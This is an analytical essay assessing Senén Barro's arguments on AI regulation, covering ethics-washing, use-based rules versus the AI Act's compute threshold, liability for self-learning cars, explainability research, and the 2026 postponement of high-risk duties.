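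Another remark Barro made at the briefing makes his reassurance harder to rely on. He said that academic research has already lost touch with the forefront of AI because governments have neglected public investment, and that companies' lack of transparency makes it hard to know what is happening or how to respond. He has an interest in saying this because he directs a public research centre, though the 2024 AI Index figures also support this view. But if university researchers can't see what the leading laboratories are building, they should be only modestly confident that no catastrophe is near, and the views of people who have worked inside those laboratories deserve more attention.

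## What Barro asks of the law, and his defence of European regulation

Barro wants binding law to restrain companies that he thinks are getting out of hand. In the law article, he makes eight requests of legal specialists, beginning with collaboration across disciplines and ending with a plea for lawyers to put more questions to AI experts. He was writing in the spring of 2024, just after the European Parliament passed the AI Act and before any company had to comply with it, so he could defend the law's design but not its results.

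### Why ethics codes are not enough

Barro thinks an ethical framework for AI is worth having, but that it must not replace the law on anything essential, because a company is free to ignore its own ethics code. Many companies have set up AI ethics committees and paid for reports, seminars and conferences. He calls much of this "AI ethics-washing", a show of commitment by companies that may have none.

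His example is an ethics committee that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank. This is weak evidence of ethics-washing, because the committee collapsed in a dispute over its membership before it had advised on anything, but it does show that a company can end a voluntary body whenever it likes. A better example for Barro came in February 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons and broke no law by doing so.

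Barro doesn't say why so many of his colleagues oppose legal limits on AI. They may worry about the cost of compliance, or that legislators will lock in rules for a technology they don't understand. He answers the second concern but not the first.

### Rules for uses

Barro starts by asking AI researchers and lawyers to learn enough of each other's fields to work together. He answers the Spanish proverb that a cobbler should stick to his shoes by saying that a shoe designer would do well to talk to foot specialists. He wants experts in law and ethics involved in AI projects from the beginning, when they can still help identify and reduce the risks.

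Barro next asks for a clear and flexible legal framework, and he makes his main argument in support of this request. He considers uncertainty about the rules one of the main obstacles to innovation, and he rejects the common claim, at least in its unqualified form, that regulation is the worst thing for it. A company that doesn't know what the law will allow in three years can't tell whether a product is worth developing. Clear limits remove that doubt, and if they are also broad, they leave plenty of room for new products.

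He offers no measurements to support this, and the argument favours clear rules in general more than European rules in particular. A clear ban would also remove uncertainty, but having no AI law would not, because courts would keep applying older laws to AI case by case. Barro's example is the dispute over training data, in which eight newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles. The companies had built their models before any court had ruled on whether such use was legal.

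Barro also argues that the law should regulate what people use AI for and what standards each use must meet, rather than particular techniques. The techniques change quickly, and legislators can't rewrite the law every few months to keep up. He says the AI Act takes this approach "at least in spirit", but warns that its details may still stifle innovation.

Barro illustrates this by comparing a basic word processor with a chatbot used by people with psychological problems. Nobody expects a sweet to meet the same rules as a medicine, he says, and the same goes for these two programs. Both may now run on the same language model, so a law on language models would have to treat them alike. It would either burden the word processor or leave the chatbot's users with too little protection. A law on uses can regulate the word processor lightly and the chatbot strictly.

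The AI Act handles this example less well than Barro implies. He describes the chatbot by who uses it, but the Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its maker declares. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression will usually count as a medical device, and so as high-risk. A general chatbot that a depressed person confides in every night usually won't, though it could do that person just as much harm. Its maker must disclose that the chatbot is a machine and must not exploit a user's disability, but these duties are much lighter than those for high-risk systems.

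The Act's rules for general-purpose models are a bigger exception to his principle, because they apply to a model however it is used. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed it and be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if people used it only to correct spelling.

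The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that only a few leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses this threshold. The threshold will also become outdated, as Barro's argument implies, because engineers keep finding ways to make models more capable with the same amount of computing. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

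Even so, there are good reasons to regulate models as well as uses. When a small company builds a mental-health chatbot on someone else's model, only the model's maker can inspect the training data or repair the model's faults. Some dangers also arise before anyone has declared a use for the model, for instance if criminals steal one that is good at finding security holes. Barro's principle works well for finished products but needs an exception for the models they are built on.

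### A car that gets worse after it is sold

Barro asks lawyers to define who is liable when AI causes harm, and he gives two examples involving self-driving cars. In the first, a car meets a sudden obstacle. A human driver would have no time to decide consciously, but an autonomous car can decide almost instantly, so its designers have to settle in advance how it should behave. Barro doesn't want each manufacturer to follow its own criteria. The second example is a car that keeps learning from the road throughout its life. Barro asks, but doesn't answer, who is responsible if that learning makes the car perform worse or behave abnormally.

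Suppose such a car gradually learns to brake later at a quiet crossing, and after two years it injures a cyclist in Spain. Spanish traffic law makes the driver liable for personal injuries even if the driver was not at fault or the vehicle was defective, so the driver's compulsory insurance would normally pay the cyclist. It is harder to say whether the insurer, or the cyclist, can recover the money from the manufacturer.

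Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. A fault the car learned later seems to fit that defence. The claimant could reply that the car's ability to learn dangerous behaviour was itself a defect from the start, but would have to persuade a court.

The revised directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, largely answers Barro's question by making the manufacturer liable. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can't avoid liability on the grounds that a fault appeared after the sale if the fault came from software still under its control. Under the preamble, whoever designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour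 causes. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive. They also leave some room for dispute about control, for example if an owner refuses a safety update or another company alters the software. Carmakers mostly train their systems centrally and send out new versions, so their control is easier to prove than in Barro's example. The AI Act adds little here, because it leaves cars mostly to vehicle-safety law.

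The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it meets Barro's request in the case of the injured cyclist. It doesn't help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty system, and the law doesn't yet offer them a good remedy. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some of those claims easier. A court could have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output if the company had broken a relevant duty, the breach had probably influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants must rely on national law, under which they may have to prove how an opaque system reached its decision.

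### Education, research and competition

Barro wants legal education for AI specialists and AI education for lawyers. His university has taught a degree in AI since 2022, with an optional three-credit course on the legal aspects. He thinks three credits are too few, but he is more troubled that students can skip the course. He wants every future lawyer to know enough about AI to interpret the laws on it. For practising lawyers, he wants short courses and professional certificates.

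On research and competition, he asks for proper protection of intellectual property and legal limits on de facto monopolies. These aims can conflict, because the largest companies own many patents and can best afford to license other people's work. A strict copyright rule on training data might protect newspapers but leave AI to the few firms able to pay them. Barro doesn't discuss this tension, although it affects his own centre, which has to find Galician text it can lawfully use on a public budget.

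### Does only Europe regulate?

In calling for international harmonisation, Barro disputes the common saying that "the US innovates, China emulates and Europe regulates". He says none of the three parts is accurate, though people may make the saying come true by repeating it. In his view, China stopped merely copying long ago. He cites the 181 federal bills on AI in the United States in 2023, up from 88 the year before, as proof that federal legislation there has greatly increased.

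Those are bills that members of Congress introduced, and few became law. Stanford's AI Index, the source of his figures, counted nine AI-related federal laws in 2022. Its running total then rose from 22 to 23, which suggests that Congress passed only one in 2023, even though the number of proposals doubled. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, but by early December 2026 it had passed no general law on the most advanced models. The states have done more. California, for example, has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

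China would have been a better example for Barro. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and those on generative AI in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The generative AI rules also serve censorship, since they require generated content to respect the state's "core socialist values". The saying is still wrong about who regulates, even if Europe has the broadest single law and China had no comprehensive one in late 2026.

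Barro gives no evidence that Europe innovates, the point his critics care about most. Ara's *Europe lacks (artificial) intelligence* (2025) describes Europe as having focused on regulation and fallen behind in a field dominated by the United States and China. The AI Act can't have caused most of that lag, because American institutions were already far ahead in 2023, before the Act existed. Older laws, such as the 2018 data protection regulation, may have contributed. Funcas' *Dependencia europea de la tecnologia estadounidense* (2026) treats the costs of regulation as an investment that could make Europe less dependent on American suppliers, provided that Europe also reforms its financial and capital markets. On that view, neither regulation alone nor its repeal would give Europe an AI industry.

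Barro wants countries to agree on common principles and then adapt them. Widely different rules burden companies that operate in several countries and help people who want to evade the law. He thinks the ban on biological weapons and the Paris climate agreement show that global commitments are possible. They also show how weak such commitments can be. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the ban, which has no inspection system, and the United States has left the Paris agreement twice. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it excludes national defence, so it does not cover the autonomous weapons on Barro's list.

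### What counts as an explanation

Barro also asks lawyers to inform the public. In support, he says the AI Act requires the population to become literate in AI, but the literacy article in the 2024 text was narrower and mainly required companies to train their own staff. Finally, he asks lawyers to question AI experts about algorithms, data, performance and risks, since nobody can write or apply useful rules without understanding the systems.

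In *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem* (April 2024), Barro and four other AI researchers, including Nannini and Alonso-Moral, examined what European law means by requiring an explanation from an AI system. They searched the EU's legal database for binding rules and proposals on data, AI and online platforms, and picked out the passages on transparency and explainability. Several researchers then sorted each passage by what someone has to explain: the data, the workings of the system or the business decisions behind it. They also recorded who gives the explanation and who receives it.

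They found no single meaning of explainability. Their example is an AI system that screens job applicants. An inspector may want to see how the system treats different groups, while a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them. In a lawsuit, a court needs evidence that both sides can challenge. A full explanation might also reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help applicants game the system.

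Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an explanation method that suits the recipient. An inspector could examine a model that adds up the separate effect of each factor, which shows the influence of, say, years of experience. Such models are simpler than the deep neural networks behind many current systems. A rejected applicant might learn more from a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result, such as two more years of experience. Nannini and colleagues also advise companies to test explanations on the people who will receive them, because a fluent explanation can confuse people or make them trust a system too much. They ask policymakers for more coherent laws and fair ways to resolve disputes.

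The paper expresses less confidence in European law than Barro's article does. It says the AI Act gives people affected by high-risk decisions a right to an explanation but doesn't define how detailed that explanation must be, and leaves much of the choice to the system's provider. Companies may avoid explainable systems because the explanations could be used as evidence against them. Barro calls this kind of uncertainty an enemy of innovation. The study analyses legal texts and a hypothetical case, so it can't show how companies or applicants behave in practice.

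The EU's Court of Justice has since cleared up part of the problem. In February 2025 it ruled, in the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check, that data protection law entitles people to an intelligible account of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, an authority or a court must weigh that claim against the person's right to the information. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* examines the AI Act's own right to an explanation and proposes a framework for balancing useful explanations against their risks. That right concerns high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

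### The postponement of 2026

Those rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the part on AI on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit to December 2027. They also moved the duties for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, and banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent.

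The main case for waiting is that companies didn't have the technical standards. The Act describes duties in general terms, and a company can show that it complies by following detailed European standards, but the standards bodies hadn't finished them. Without them, a small firm would have had to work out what counts as, for example, adequate data quality, and might have paid for the wrong solution. ECIJA's *The European Parliament promotes the 'AI Digital Omnibus'* (2026) also mentions the risk of disproportionate burdens and the need for legal clarity.

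The delay harms the people whom the Act should protect. de la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, stresses that it postpones protection from tools used in employment and migration. A job applicant or an asylum seeker may not know that such a tool is involved, and won't get back a chance lost in 2026 once the rules apply. Ara's *Europe lowers its expectations again* (2025) had criticised the proposal as one of many reversals by the Commission. Meanwhile, on 26 May 2026, Spain's government approved a bill for Congress that adapts the Act to Spanish law and creates an inventory of AI systems used in the state's administrative procedures, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026).

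Barro doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the postponement, and his argument about uncertainty could support either side. Duties are unclear until the standards are finished, which favours waiting. But a government that changes the date shortly before a deadline also creates uncertainty, and it penalises companies that prepared in time. Verfassungsblog develops this second argument. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, says its real problems are unfinished standards, overlapping authorities and too few bodies qualified to assess products, and that extra time solves none of them.

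By Barro's reasoning, the delay makes sense only if the standards are ready well before December 2027. If they aren't, companies will face the same doubts again and have good reason to expect another postponement.
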